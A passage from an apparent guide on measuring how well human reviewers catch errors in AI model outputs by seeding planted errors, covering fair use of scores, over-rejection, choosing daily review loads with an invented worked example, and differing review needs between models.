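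Staff may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Some airports do reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Chance variation is a strong reason not to do this with monthly scores. With 22 tests a month, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% will score below 60% in about one month out of five, so a rule that sent everyone below 60% for retraining would send this reviewer about twice a year. An employer can tell staff about the testing, report results for the whole team and use them to adjust workloads. Reviewers can also help choose the errors used to test other teams.

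Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so measured catch rates probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform. Seeding errors continuously, rather than in a one-week exercise, reduces this problem because any output on any day could be a test.

Reviewers can also reach a target catch rate by rejecting too much, since someone who rejects everything catches every planted error. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of errors but rejects 30% of good outputs, while another catches 70% and rejects 3%. The second has a lower catch rate but is better at telling good outputs from bad, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4 against 1.8. A team should therefore include outputs it has confirmed are good in the test, report wrong rejections alongside the catch rate, and count a catch only when the reviewer identifies the actual error.

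### Setting the review load

A team can use measured catch rates to decide how many outputs each reviewer should get:

1. Set aside fixed hours for checking, and prepare seeded errors and confirmed good outputs.
2. Try several daily loads, changing them weekly in random order so that practice doesn't favour the later ones. Use low-stakes outputs, or have someone check them again.
3. Decide the lowest acceptable catch rate from the harm that missed errors would do.
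4. Choose the highest load that stays above that rate even at the bottom of the margin, without too many wrong rejections.
5. If more outputs arrive, add reviewers, send people only the riskiest outputs or produce fewer.
6. Continue seeding, and repeat the trial when the model, the review screen or the type of work changes.

Suppose ten reviewers with 90 minutes a day try three workloads for four weeks each. One output in 20 contains a planted error, and the team wants to catch at least 65% of errors. The results are invented.

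| Outputs per reviewer per day | Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | Good outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 of 200 | 80% ± 5.5 points | 4% |
| 40 | 280 of 400 | 70% ± 4.5 points | 4% |
| 60 | 270 of 600 | 45% ± 4 points | 3% |

The team should give each reviewer 40 outputs a day, of which 38 are real, so ten reviewers can handle 380 real outputs. If 570 arrive and 2% are wrong, they contain about 11.4 errors. Reviewers given 60 outputs each would catch 5.1 of those errors. If they reviewed a random 380 and the team released the rest unchecked, they would catch 5.3 with a third less reading. If software could pick 380 that contained 90% of the errors, they would catch 7.2. With five more reviewers, the team could check every output and catch 8.0.

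A new model can need a different amount of human review even if it is about as accurate as the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.
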